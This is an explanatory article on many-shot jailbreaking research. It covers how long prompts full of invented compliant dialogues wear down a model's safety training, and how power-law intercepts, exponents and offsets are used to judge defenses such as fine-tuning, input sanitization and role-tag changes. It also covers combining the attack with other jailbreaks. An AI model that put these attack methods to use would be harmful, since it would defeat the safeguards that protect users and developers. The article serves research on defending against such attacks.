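# Intercept and exponent as the test of defenses against many-shot jailbreaking

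## Many-shot jailbreaking and the curve that describes it

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model past the restrictions its developer trained into it. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes one long prompt containing dozens or hundreds of invented dialogues, called "shots", in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and places a real harmful request at the end. A model that would refuse that request if it were asked alone becomes more likely to answer it.

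Anil, Durmus and colleagues described the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* in April 2024, and a revised version appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later that year. Many of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The team found that the attack grows stronger with added shots along a regular curve described by three numbers. This let them compare defenses by checking which of the three numbers each defense changes.

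### Context windows, in-context learning and safety training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is all the text it can refer to while producing an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to a working memory. At the start of 2023, a window held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's public summary of the research. By the time of that post, some windows held a million tokens or more. Windows of a million tokens are now ordinary, and Claude Fable 5.2 has one, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The attack needs a large window, and the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues tried on one set of harmful requests ran to nearly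 70,000 tokens.

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, then a new English word, the model will translate the new word without being told to. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change. The best-known early demonstration is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper tested the model with no examples ("zero-shot"), with one, and with as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). More examples improved performance, and larger models benefited more. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge that the model already has from its original training.

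Safety training has the opposite effect. After a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example prompts paired with the answers they want and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and developers adjust the weights to favor answers that scored well.

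Both kinds of training use role tags, which tell a chat model whether text comes from the system, the user or the assistant. The model learns to treat text differently according to its role. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that during training, text in the assistant's role usually shows the model behaving as its developers intend, while text in the user's role may contain anything. A many-shot prompt fills the assistant's role with invented examples of bad behavior. A few examples don't overcome the safety training, but with enough of them, according to Ackerman and Panickssery, in-context learning overrides it and the model behaves like the assistant in the examples.

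### Two ways to measure an attack

The obvious measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Anil and colleagues judged the answers with a classifier they made by giving Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labeled examples. It agreed with human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test answers. Judges differ in what they count as harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 and gives a low score to an answer that does not refuse but offers nothing specific or usable.

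A success rate can also miss large changes when compliance is rare. If a model complies once in a million attempts, a test with a few hundred requests will almost certainly record zero, and it will very probably record zero again after an attack makes compliance a hundred times more likely.

The second measure avoids this by reading the model's probabilities directly. The researcher fixes a harmful answer in advance and computes how probable the model considers it, given the shots and the final request. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

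NLL = −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

Here q₁, a₁ and so on are the questions and answers in the n shots, q\* is the real request and a\* is the chosen harmful answer. Anil and colleagues averaged this quantity over many requests and many selections of shots. The NLL is 0 for an answer that is certain, 4.6 for one with a probability of one in a hundred, and 13.8 for one in a million. In the case above, the probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand and the NLL drops from 13.8 to 9.2, which is easy to see. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so Anil and colleagues left out Google DeepMind's models, which did not provide it.

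NLL is a proxy, and its absolute level can mislead. The NLL of an answer is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens, so for a long answer it can run into the hundreds. For Claude 2.0 on one set of harmful requests, the curves lay between roughly 400 and 560. At those values, the model would essentially never write the chosen answer word for word. Yet with 64 shots it gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of such requests, depending on the topic, because there are countless other ways to word a harmful answer. The useful information is in how the NLL changes as shots are added. Ackerman and Panickssery instead report the average NLL per token. If the answers are of similar length, this rescales the whole curve without changing its exponent, but levels from the two papers can't be compared directly.

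### The power law

Plotted against the number of shots, the NLL of harmful answers follows a power law:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

The number of shots is n, and C sets the height at which the curve starts. A larger exponent α means that the NLL, and with it the model's resistance, falls faster as shots are added. The offset K is the NLL that remains however many shots the attacker adds.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

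log NLL(n) = log C − α·log n

which is the equation of a straight line. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the line has height log C at one shot (the logarithm of 1 is 0) and falls with a slope of −α. That is where the words "intercept" and "slope" come from. When K is positive the line bends and levels out toward K.

As an invented example, suppose the harmful answer is the single word "yes", with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

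| Shots | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

Each fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL, so the points fall on a straight line on logarithmic axes. The probability column looks quite different. Someone running a few dozen trials at each length would probably see no successful attacks at one or four shots and then a sudden failure somewhere past sixteen, although the underlying curve has no break. If K were 1 instead of 0, the probability could never rise above 37%, however many shots were used. Some offset is unavoidable for long free-text answers and has nothing to do with safety, since even a fully compliant model spreads its probability over many wordings.

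Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the zero-shot likelihood of a successful attack, but the formula has no finite value at n = 0. Their appendix offers a variant, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another fitted constant. This variant equals C + K at zero shots, and they found that it fit one of their datasets accurately even when n was small. For most purposes, "intercept" means the model's resistance with few or no shots.

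A higher NLL means a less probable harmful answer, so a higher intercept means a safer model. Anil and colleagues write in their main text that safety training increased the intercept, but in the caption to the matching graphs they write that it decreased the intercept. Both sentences describe the same result, a lower chance of harm at zero shots, and the caption seems to use "intercept" for the probability instead of the NLL. The main text's usage fits the formula. The exponent α is positive, but the fitted line slopes downward, so Ackerman and Panickssery, who report the line's slope, mostly give negative values for undefended models. A flatter line has a slope nearer zero and a smaller α.

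### The original measurements

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, using three kinds of test. One was a collection of harmful requests in four categories. Another consisted of yes-or-no questions from a personality questionnaire, on which a jailbroken model professes traits such as psychopathy. For the last they took ordinary, harmless questions and checked whether the model had begun to insult the user. They summarize the outcome as no effect at 5 shots and consistent success at 256. The success rates on the harmful requests, which they measured up to 205 shots, show how gradual the change was:

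| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompts. In the top rows, most of the differences come down to one answer more or less, so the rate can't reliably show small changes there, as described earlier. The NLL on the same requests followed a power law in all four categories, with similar exponents even though the subjects were very different. Insults took far fewer shots, and Claude 2.0 passed a 50% rate at about 8. "No effect at 5" is therefore fair for the harmful requests but probably understates the effect on insults.

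The researchers then put the psychopathy questions to four other models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), and Mistral 7B. With around 128 shots, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time. With enough shots, each model's NLL followed a straight line on logarithmic axes. A separate group within the team, using its own code, tested Claude 2.0 on HarmBench, a public benchmark of jailbreaks, and found that the many-shot attack succeeded more often than the other techniques in the benchmark.

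Two further results show the intercept and the exponent moving independently. Changing the role tags in the invented dialogues shifted the intercept substantially but barely changed the exponent. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, meaning that they learned from the shots faster. The second result is more worrying because it suggests that the same ability that makes a larger model useful also makes it easier to attack this way.

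Ackerman and Panickssery found the same kind of power law in a later open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024.

Anil and colleagues also looked for the curve in harmless tasks. They gave the base model that was fine-tuned into Claude 2.0 growing numbers of worked examples from six standard datasets of trivia, logic and common-sense questions. The NLL of the target answers again fell along power laws. The team took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. The shared shape is suggestive at best, since quite different processes can produce power laws. But if they are right, a defense that stops a model from learning from harmful examples may also damage its ability to learn from harmless ones, and users rely on that ability constantly.

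A defender would ideally bring the exponent close to zero, so that no number of examples could teach the model to misbehave. Raising the intercept without changing the exponent only increases the number of examples the attack needs, which is what Anil and colleagues report for the fine-tuning they tried. They therefore asked whether each defense raised the intercept or reduced the exponent.

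## What a change in intercept, exponent or offset buys the defender

A higher intercept and a smaller exponent both make an attack longer, but not by the same amount. To compare them, pick a danger threshold T, the NLL at which harmful answers become likely enough to matter. Setting C·n^(−α) + K equal to T and solving for n gives the number of shots at which the curve reaches it:

n\* = (C / (T − K))^(1/α)

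When K is zero, this becomes n\* = (C/T)^(1/α). When K is at least T, there is no solution because the curve stays above the threshold at any length. Anil and colleagues use their power law to forecast how long an attack must be. The formula for n\* and the worked figures below are illustrations derived from that law, not results from their paper.

### Shots needed to reach a threshold

Suppose the harmful answer is a single word and T is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 37%.

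| Model | C | α | K | Shots to reach T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| C doubled | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| Exponent halved | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 |
| Offset of 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Offset of 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,600 |
| Offset above 1 | 4 | 0.5 | > 1 | never |

Doubling C multiplies the number of shots an attack needs by 2^(1/α), which is 4 here. Halving the exponent α squares the number. If an attack on the undefended model needed 100 shots, doubling C would raise that to 400 and halving α would raise it to 10,000. Raising the offset adds few shots at first, but many as the offset approaches the threshold.

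The benefit of a higher C also depends on the exponent α. Doubling C multiplies the required shots by 16 when α is 0.25, but only by 2 when α is 1. Since larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, the same proportional rise in C would increase their required shots by a smaller factor.

Anil and colleagues write that a unit increase in the intercept brings an exponential increase in the shots an attacker needs. This is true if the intercept is log C, the height of the line on logarithmic axes. Adding 1 to log C multiplies the shots needed by e^(1/α), or about 7.4 when α is 0.5. The number of shots grows as a power of C itself rather than exponentially.

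### A second attack can cancel a higher intercept

An attacker who finds a way to halve C cancels a defense that doubled it. In the example, the number of shots needed against the defended model falls from 64 back to 16. The same trick cuts the number needed against the undefended model from 16 to 4.

Anil and colleagues tested this by combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks. One, a "competing objectives" attack, sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. On requests about illegal or regulated goods, this combination made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tried. On the HarmBench benchmark, 128 shots alone succeeded on 31% of requests, and adding prompts from other attacks raised that to around 40%. They concluded that combining attacks can lower the intercept and so sharply reduce the prompt length an attacker needs.

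Their other combination, which used an adversarial suffix, gave mixed results. An optimization procedure with access to a model's internals selects the suffix's tokens to make compliance more likely. The suffix greatly raised the chance of a harmful answer when the prompt had no shots, but had a much smaller effect in long prompts. The researchers suspected that it worked only at certain positions in the text. When they optimized a suffix inside ten-shot prompts, its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of shots.

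The first suffix also shows that comparing slopes alone can mislead. It lowered the start of the curve much more than the end. This helped the attacker at the short end, but it also flattened the curve, which would look like an improvement in safety to anyone who checked only the slope.

Attackers may not need a second jailbreak. In the original experiments, the changes to role tags that shifted the intercept seemed to do so in the attacker's favor, possibly because safety training had not covered the unfamiliar formats.

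### Reducing the exponent or raising the offset

For these reasons, Anil and colleagues doubt that a defense can last if it leaves the exponent unchanged. They say an effective solution should reduce the slope or increase the offset K on harmful tasks. A model that stopped learning from any examples would also meet this criterion, so a fair test has to check that the slope on harmless tasks stays steep.

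The criterion separates defenses that look identical at one prompt length. The two defended models with C = 8, α = 0.5 and C = 4, α = 0.25 both have an NLL of exactly 2 at 16 shots. A success-rate test at that length could not distinguish them, but the first reaches the threshold at 64 shots and the second at 256.

The offset, K, is harder to interpret than the exponent. For a one-word answer, K caps the probability of harm at e^(−K), so keeping that probability below one in a million takes a K of about 13.8. For long answers, part of K reflects the many possible wordings. A defense could therefore raise K by changing the model's style, which would make the tested answer less likely but leave other harmful answers as likely as before. A sensible check would be to compare K with its value for a model that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. Anil and colleagues used such a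 model to write their shots.

### The start of the curve and the choice of formula

The intercept on logarithmic axes is really the one-shot value: C, or C + K when there is an offset. A model could refuse firmly with no examples and give way after one, and its fitted intercept might not reveal the difference. Anil and colleagues call their variant with a finite starting value, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, a bounded power law. Its constant n_c sets roughly how many shots it takes before the curve begins to fall like an ordinary power law. Solving for the threshold gives

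n\* = n_c·[(C / (T − K))^(1/α) − 1]

With C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 and T = 1, the attack needs 15 shots when n_c is 1 and 60 when n_c is 4. Zero-shot resistance and the exponent are the same in both cases, but at long lengths the n_c = 4 curve is almost indistinguishable from a pure power law with C doubled to 8. A higher fitted intercept can therefore mean that the model refuses more firmly when asked directly, or only that it takes more examples to weaken its resistance.

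When K is zero, the bounded law's slope on logarithmic axes at n shots is −α·n/(n + n_c), so at n = n_c it is half as steep as it eventually becomes. A defense that raised n_c would therefore flatten the slope measured with short prompts, even if the exponent α had not changed.

It is uncertain whether the bounded law is the better description. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit well only because it has an extra parameter. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared both power laws with two other formulas on small models trained from scratch on artificial data. All four fitted the complete curves about equally well. When each was fitted to the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest, the bounded law had the largest error, 0.114 as a fraction of the average value, against 0.062 for the plain power law and 0.049 for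 a formula derived from Bayes' theorem. On seven publicly available models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. These comparisons used probabilities instead of NLL, but they are a reason for caution about n\*, which is often extrapolated well beyond the measured points.

A visible gap between two curves can be attributed to the exponent α or the offset K, depending on which formula the researcher fits. For two ordinary question sets, Anil and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for shots and model size, in which every model has the same exponent for shots and size changes only the offset. In their jailbreaking results, larger models had larger exponents. These results don't contradict each other, because the datasets and models were different and the two-term formula did not work for the psychopathy questions.

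A more basic disagreement concerns how much a higher starting resistance buys. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, model an AI system as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. Each harmful example adds, on average, a fixed amount of evidence for the harmful mode. If w is that amount and L₀ is the starting log-odds, then

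log-odds of the harmful mode = L₀ + w·n

With L₀ = −8 and evidence per example w = 0.5, the two modes become equally likely at 16 shots. If safety training makes the harmful mode ten times less likely at the start, L₀ falls by 2.3 and the attack needs about 4.6 more shots, the same increase as for an attack that needed 200. In the power law, doubling C multiplies the required shots, so it adds more to a longer attack. If Zhang and colleagues are right, defenses that change only the starting point are weaker than the power law suggests. Halving w doubles the required shots from 16 to 32.

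Their formula does not produce a power law for a single request. If the harmful mode always gives the harmful answer, the NLL falls almost linearly at first and then exponentially toward zero. Anil and colleagues found straight lines on logarithmic axes, which is evidence against the formula as a description of their data, unless averaging over many requests produced those lines.

### A constant can flatten the line

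A slope on logarithmic axes measures proportional change. If a constant is added to every NLL value, each shot still lowers the NLL by the same amount, but that amount is a smaller proportion of the total, so the line flattens. Doubling every value leaves the slope unchanged, even though each shot now lowers the NLL by twice as much.

| | Original | 4 added | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL at 1 shot | 4 | 8 | 8 |
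| NLL at 4 shots | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| NLL at 16 shots | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Apparent exponent | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Rise in probability, 1 to 16 shots | 20-fold | 20-fold | 403-fold |

In the middle column, the exponent is still 0.5 and the curve has gained an offset of 4, although the exponent seems to have fallen by two-thirds. The curve never falls below an NLL of 4, but a straight line through the column's points would reach 1 at around 200,000 shots.

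The middle column is a good defense if the constant reflects a real reluctance to answer. The harmful answer is then about 55 times less likely at every length, and the criterion counts a higher offset as a success. But the constant may mean nothing if it comes from a change in preferred wording. The slope alone can't distinguish these cases. Estimating K separately helps, but it requires prompts long enough for the curve to begin leveling out. Ackerman and Panickssery, who report flatter slopes after fine-tuning, fitted straight lines without an offset. They also had two other language models judge the answers the model actually wrote, which guards against the wording problem.

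The last column is relevant to the opposite finding, a higher intercept with an unchanged slope. Although the slope is the same, the examples have a much larger effect on probability than before, because they also undo part of the added resistance.

### A slope can persist when harmful answers are rare

A curve may keep falling without coming close to the danger threshold. Ackerman and Panickssery found this when they tested Llama 3.1 8B with input sanitization, which removes genuine role tags from user-supplied text and forces the attacker to use imitations. On one set of harmful questions, the slope was still clearly negative (−0.022 ± 0.002), yet at 48 shots both judges rated 99% of the model's answers appropriate, compared with 54% and 56% with genuine tags. The logarithm of the per-token NLL differed by just 0.05 between the two conditions. Small differences in level can matter a great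 deal because they add up over the tokens of a long answer.

They then compared NLL levels with observed success rates to estimate their own danger threshold, an NLL of around 1.0 per token, where jailbreaks on this set begin. They projected that their fine-tuned model would reach that level at about 2⁸, or 256, shots, which would take roughly 32,000 tokens, four times the model's context window. So a model with a falling curve could still be safe from this attack in practice.

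Projections of this kind are very sensitive to the exponent. In the invented example with C = 4 and T = 1, an exponent of 0.25 gives 256 shots, while 0.30 gives 102 and 0.20 gives 1,024. The slope behind the projection for Llama, −0.011 ± 0.002, has a similar relative uncertainty, so the figure of 256 is only a rough guide.

Whether a harmful answer is rare also depends on how many times people try to get one. If its probability is one in a million, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A threshold that is adequate for one conversation may therefore be too low for a service with a billion users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) examines how such risks grow with the scale of deployment. It proposes tracking the highest probability that any query has of producing the unwanted behavior, as a sign of how close the model is to producing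 it. The forecasts work best when past queries resemble future ones, which is a doubtful assumption when an attacker designs prompts to be unusual.

### Averages hide differences between requests

An average NLL can look reassuring even when some requests are almost undefended. Suppose half of the requests have an NLL of 7 at any number of shots, and the other half fall from 1 at one shot to 0.5 at four and 0.25 at sixteen. The average goes from 4 to 3.75 to 3.625, and the apparent exponent is about 0.04. By the slope test, this defense has nearly succeeded, even though the probability of the harmful answer has risen from 37% to 78% for half of the requests.

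The same average NLL is also a poor guide to the success rate. An NLL of 3.625 corresponds to a probability of 2.7%, but the average probability over all the requests is 39%. In real measurements on Claude 2.0, the four categories of harmful request had similar exponents but very different success rates at 205 shots.

Averaging over requests may even create the power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied attacks that repeat the same request. For each request, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaging the success rates over requests before taking the logarithm gave a power law, because a small group of very resistant requests dominated the result after many attempts. Consistent with this explanation, Llama 3 8B showed no power law because it had no such resistant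 group: every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts.

This result concerns repeated attempts, not added shots, so it doesn't prove that many-shot curves arise in the same way. But it does show that an exponent can reflect the mix of requests in a test set as much as the model. Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent fitted to repeated attempts drifts as the number of attempts grows. Researchers could check for both problems by publishing curves for individual requests along with the average.

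### Delay may be enough in a finite context window

The context window limits how many shots an attacker can use, so a defense that only raises the intercept is sufficient if n\* exceeds that limit. Anil and colleagues concede that this might be enough for products with a bounded context, and they judge that existing safety training already handles the short version of the attack. They reject shortening the window as a solution because it would make models less useful.

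Longer context windows have made the required delay much larger. The longest prompts in the original tests used roughly 340 tokens per shot, so a million-token window could hold about 2,900 shots. With α = 0.5, K = 0 and T = 1, a defense would have to raise C to about 54 to keep an attack from reaching the threshold within that window, compared with 4 for the undefended model in the example. If a second attack halved C, the defense would have to raise it to about 108.

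Context windows have grown about 250-fold since the start of 2023. To keep pace, C would have had to rise by a factor of 250^α, which is about 16 when α is 0.5 and 63 when α is 0.75. A developer relying on a higher intercept has to repeat the calculation whenever the window grows, the model gets better at learning from examples, or someone finds a new attack to combine with the shots.

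## Fine-tuning experiments that left the slope unchanged

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could stop many-shot jailbreaking. They tracked models through ordinary supervised and reinforcement training, and through versions of each that included attack prompts. In every case the intercept rose, the exponent stayed about the same, and the offset K did not shift significantly. The models belong to the Claude 2 generation, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the results now matter mainly as evidence about training methods.

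### Ordinary safety training

The researchers measured the curve at several points during training to check whether more of the usual safety training, with more data and computing power, could solve the problem. If the exponent had shrunk steadily from one snapshot to the next, a longer run might eventually have brought it close to zero.

The insult test used 568 harmless questions, each paired with an insulting answer. The researchers measured the supervised run after 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 100% of training, and the reinforcement learning run at five points between 20% and 80%. They also measured reinforcement learning on the deception requests at 30%, 70% and 100%, but showed no matching supervised curves.

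In all three sets of curves, more training made the harmful answers less likely at the start, but adding shots still made them more likely, and the exponent did not decrease. Reinforcement learning seems to have raised the intercept more than supervised training did. The insult graph for supervised training covers NLLs from about 100 to 120, while the one for reinforcement learning covers about 100 to 160.

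The researchers do not say how many extra shots an attack needed because of this rise. Readers can't work it out from the success rates of the finished Claude 2.0 either, because there are no matching rates for a model from before safety training.

### The temperature control

Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in general, so that it gives less probability to any answer it was already unlikely to choose, harmful or not. Anil and colleagues therefore checked whether this effect could explain most of the rise in the intercept.

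Developers can adjust a model's confidence after training through a setting called the temperature. At each step, the model gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature brings the probabilities of candidate tokens closer together. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the one needed for the harmful answer has a 1% probability at T = 1. Increasing T to 1.3 raises its probability to 2.8% and lowers its NLL from 4.6 to 3.6. But a needed token that started at 90% falls to 84%, and its NLL rises from 0.11 to 0.17. A long answer contains tokens of both kinds, so its total NLL is lowest at an intermediate temperature.

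The team ran the insult test on Claude 2.0 at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The intercept was lowest at 1.3, as one would expect if the model were somewhat overconfident. The improvement was small compared with the intercept's rise during reinforcement learning, so a general change in confidence is probably not the main cause of that rise.

The control tests only one uniform adjustment on the finished model, and it concerns the intercept, not the exponent. It also can't detect a change in the model's preferred wording, which would make the test answers less likely without making the model safer.

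### Supervised training on attack prompts

The researchers next trained a model on the attack. They wanted it to give a harmless answer whatever the examples in the prompt looked like, and to keep its ability to use long prompts. They varied whether the example questions, the example answers and the final question were harmful, which gave eight combinations. The final answer in the training data was always harmless.

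The fine-tuning experiments tested four of the eight combinations. For two of those, they measured the probability of a harmful final answer, the opposite of what the training rewarded.

| Example questions | Example answers | Final question | Answer trained | Answer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
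| Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Not tested |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Not tested |
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Not tested |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Not tested |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |

The last row describes the standard attack. The second row covers cases such as insults, where the question is harmless and only the answer is bad.

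The harmless answers came from two existing datasets that Anthropic used to train models to be helpful and harmless. An instruction-following model without safety training wrote the harmful ones. Training prompts contained 1 to 10 shots and test prompts 1 to 30. The researchers measured the curves before training and after about 134, 268, 536 and 1,073 million tokens. The appendix labels these figures as tokens, but a graph in the main text labels them as reinforcement learning steps. A billion tokens would fill roughly 290,000 ten-shot prompts if each shot were as long as in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0, so a shortage of training data seems unlikely to explain the unchanged slope.

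As training went on, the model became less likely to give harmful answers to both kinds of attack prompt when the prompt contained few shots, so the intercept rose. Anil and colleagues describe the exponent as "largely unaffected" and conclude that this kind of training does not stop a model from learning harmful behavior from patterns in its prompt.

In all four tested combinations, the final question and answer are of the same kind as the examples. This suits the way the team computed NLL. A model reading a prompt with 30 question-and-answer pairs assigns a probability to every answer, so one pass gives measurements after 0, 1, 2 and more examples. But the team didn't test cases where the final question differs in kind from the examples. An attacker who can't write good examples of the exact harm would have to use examples of something else. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers found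 that such attacks still worked on Claude 2.0 if the examples were varied enough.

### The slope that did go to zero

In the same supervised run, the slope on harmless answers converged to zero, though the researchers were trying to remove a different slope. Before training, examples of harmless answers made further harmless answers more likely, as in-context learning would predict. After enough training, these examples no longer made any difference.

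Anil and colleagues explain that the model had learned what the harmless answers in the dataset look like. Once that knowledge is in the weights, examples in the prompt add nothing, so the flat curve doesn't show that the model lost its general ability to learn from examples. The results don't show that it kept this ability either, because the four test combinations include no unfamiliar task, such as working out a new rule from examples. A developer would need to test the model on such a task before using the method.

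Supervised training directly raised the probability of the harmless answers, and their slope disappeared. Harmful answers never appeared as final answers in the training data, so they became less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. A harmful answer can become much less likely in this way while the model remains sensitive to the examples before it. The experiment therefore shows that about a billion tokens of this particular training did not change the slope on harmful answers, not that fine-tuning is unable to change a slope. Arora and colleagues later offered a Bayesian account of why suppressed behavior returns when a prompt contains enough examples of it.

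### Reinforcement learning on attack prompts

Supervised training only shows a model good answers, while reinforcement learning can also penalize bad ones. If an attack prompt works, a second model trained to predict human preferences gives the harmful answer a low score, and training makes that answer less likely.

The researchers started with a model that had not had reinforcement learning, because the attack was more likely to work on it. They used their standard mixture of training prompts but replaced the part meant to teach harmlessness with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. They measured the curves at the start and after 50, 100, 150 and 200 training steps. Changing the share of many-shot prompts, up to half of the mixture, made no qualitative difference.

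The result matched that of the supervised experiment. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few shots, but adding shots still raised their likelihood at about the same rate as before.

Anil and colleagues called the model a snapshot of Claude Instant in the April 2024 version of the paper and "a smaller Claude 2.0 instance" in the NeurIPS version. Both could refer to the same model, since Claude Instant was Anthropic's smaller and faster model at the time, and the checkpoints and graph ranges are the same in both versions. In either case, it was not the full-size Claude 2.0 used in most of the other experiments.

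A weakness of this design is that reinforcement learning can penalize only the answers a model writes. Even with 16 shots, the finished Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most about 6% of harmful requests. The starting model was probably easier to attack, but the researchers don't report how often it gave harmful answers during training. If such answers became rare after the first few dozen steps, the rest of the run would have had little to penalize, even though the NLL curve still sloped downward.

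Unlike in the supervised run, the NLL of harmless answers went up, meaning the model became less likely to write the harmless test answers word for word. Anil and colleagues suggest this happened because the training mixture also included general examples of helpful behavior, which moved the model's style away from that of the test answers.

That explanation is plausible, but it complicates the main result, because the harmful test answers also came from a different model. If reinforcement learning made the model less likely to reproduce other models' wording in general, part of the rise in the harmful intercept may reflect style rather than safety. The temperature control doesn't rule this out. The success rate before and after training would have helped separate the two effects, because a classifier judges whether an answer is harmful regardless of its wording.

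### How small a change in slope the curves could reveal

The test answers were long, so their NLLs were large, roughly 250 to 330 on the targeted experiments' graphs for harmful questions with harmful answers. At such levels, a rise in C and a rise in K can look almost identical over 30 shots. The next table illustrates this with invented curves on the scale of the insult test. Before training, C is 100, α is 0.05 and K is 0. Training then either raises C by 10% or raises K to 10.

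| | Before training | C raised by 10% | Offset of 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL at 1 shot | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| NLL at 10 shots | 89.1 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| NLL at 30 shots | 84.4 | 92.8 | 94.4 |
| Shots to reach an NLL of 80 | 87 | about 580 | about 1,250 |

At 30 shots, the two trained curves differ by less than 2%. A straight line fitted to the last column would have an exponent of about 0.045 instead of 0.05, and a researcher could reasonably call the exponent "largely unaffected". But the attack needs more than twice as many shots in the last column as in the middle one. Raising the offset is one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues say an effective solution should make.

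This doesn't mean their training raised K. They looked for a shift and found no significant one. But a few dozen shots may be too few to measure K precisely, and the text gives no fitted values for K or the exponent in these runs.

The paper reports no error bars. In the required NeurIPS checklist, the researchers argue that trends repeated across several datasets are more useful than high precision on one. That is reasonable support for the broad claim that supervised and reinforcement training, with and without attack prompts, produced no clear drop in the exponent, since a large drop would have been hard to miss. But it does less to rule out a small change. Neighboring points on each curve also come from largely the same questions and answers, which makes the curves smoother but means that the points are not independent measurements. Because the models, data and code are proprietary, outside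 researchers can't repeat the runs to check for a small change.

### Role tags and model size

Like fine-tuning, changing the role tags moved the intercept but not the exponent. Anil and colleagues tried three changes on the insult test: they swapped the user and assistant tags, translated the tags into another language, and replaced them with "Question" and "Answer".

The April version describes the second change as translating the dialogues themselves. The NeurIPS wording fits the purpose of the experiment better, since the other two changes concern only the tags. If the NeurIPS wording is correct, the experiment provides little evidence about attacks written entirely in another language.

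The NeurIPS version also analyzes what happens inside a model when the tags are unfamiliar. The researchers computed the average difference between the model's internal activity at real user tags and assistant tags in 1,000 conversations, which gave them a direction in the model's internal representation that separates the two roles. They then replaced the tags in 100 other conversations with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the model's representation of each replacement word moved toward the role it stood for.

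This helps explain why the slope hardly changes, because after a few shots the model treats the new labels much like the old ones. It doesn't explain why the new labels seemed to help the attacker. If anything, a model that first has to infer who is speaking should take longer to learn from the examples.

Given the formatting result, a rise in the intercept measured with standard tags may not hold for other tags. The researchers report no test of their specially trained models with altered tags, so it is unknown how much of the added resistance would remain.

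The exponent did increase with model size. The team found this by fitting a separate curve to each of five sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, all of which had been through reinforcement learning.

It is unclear how general this pattern is. The main text refers readers to an appendix for matching results on insults, but that appendix covers the psychopathy questions instead, with an older family of models. On two ordinary benchmarks, TruthfulQA and the arithmetic test GSM8K, a single exponent fit all model sizes in that older family.

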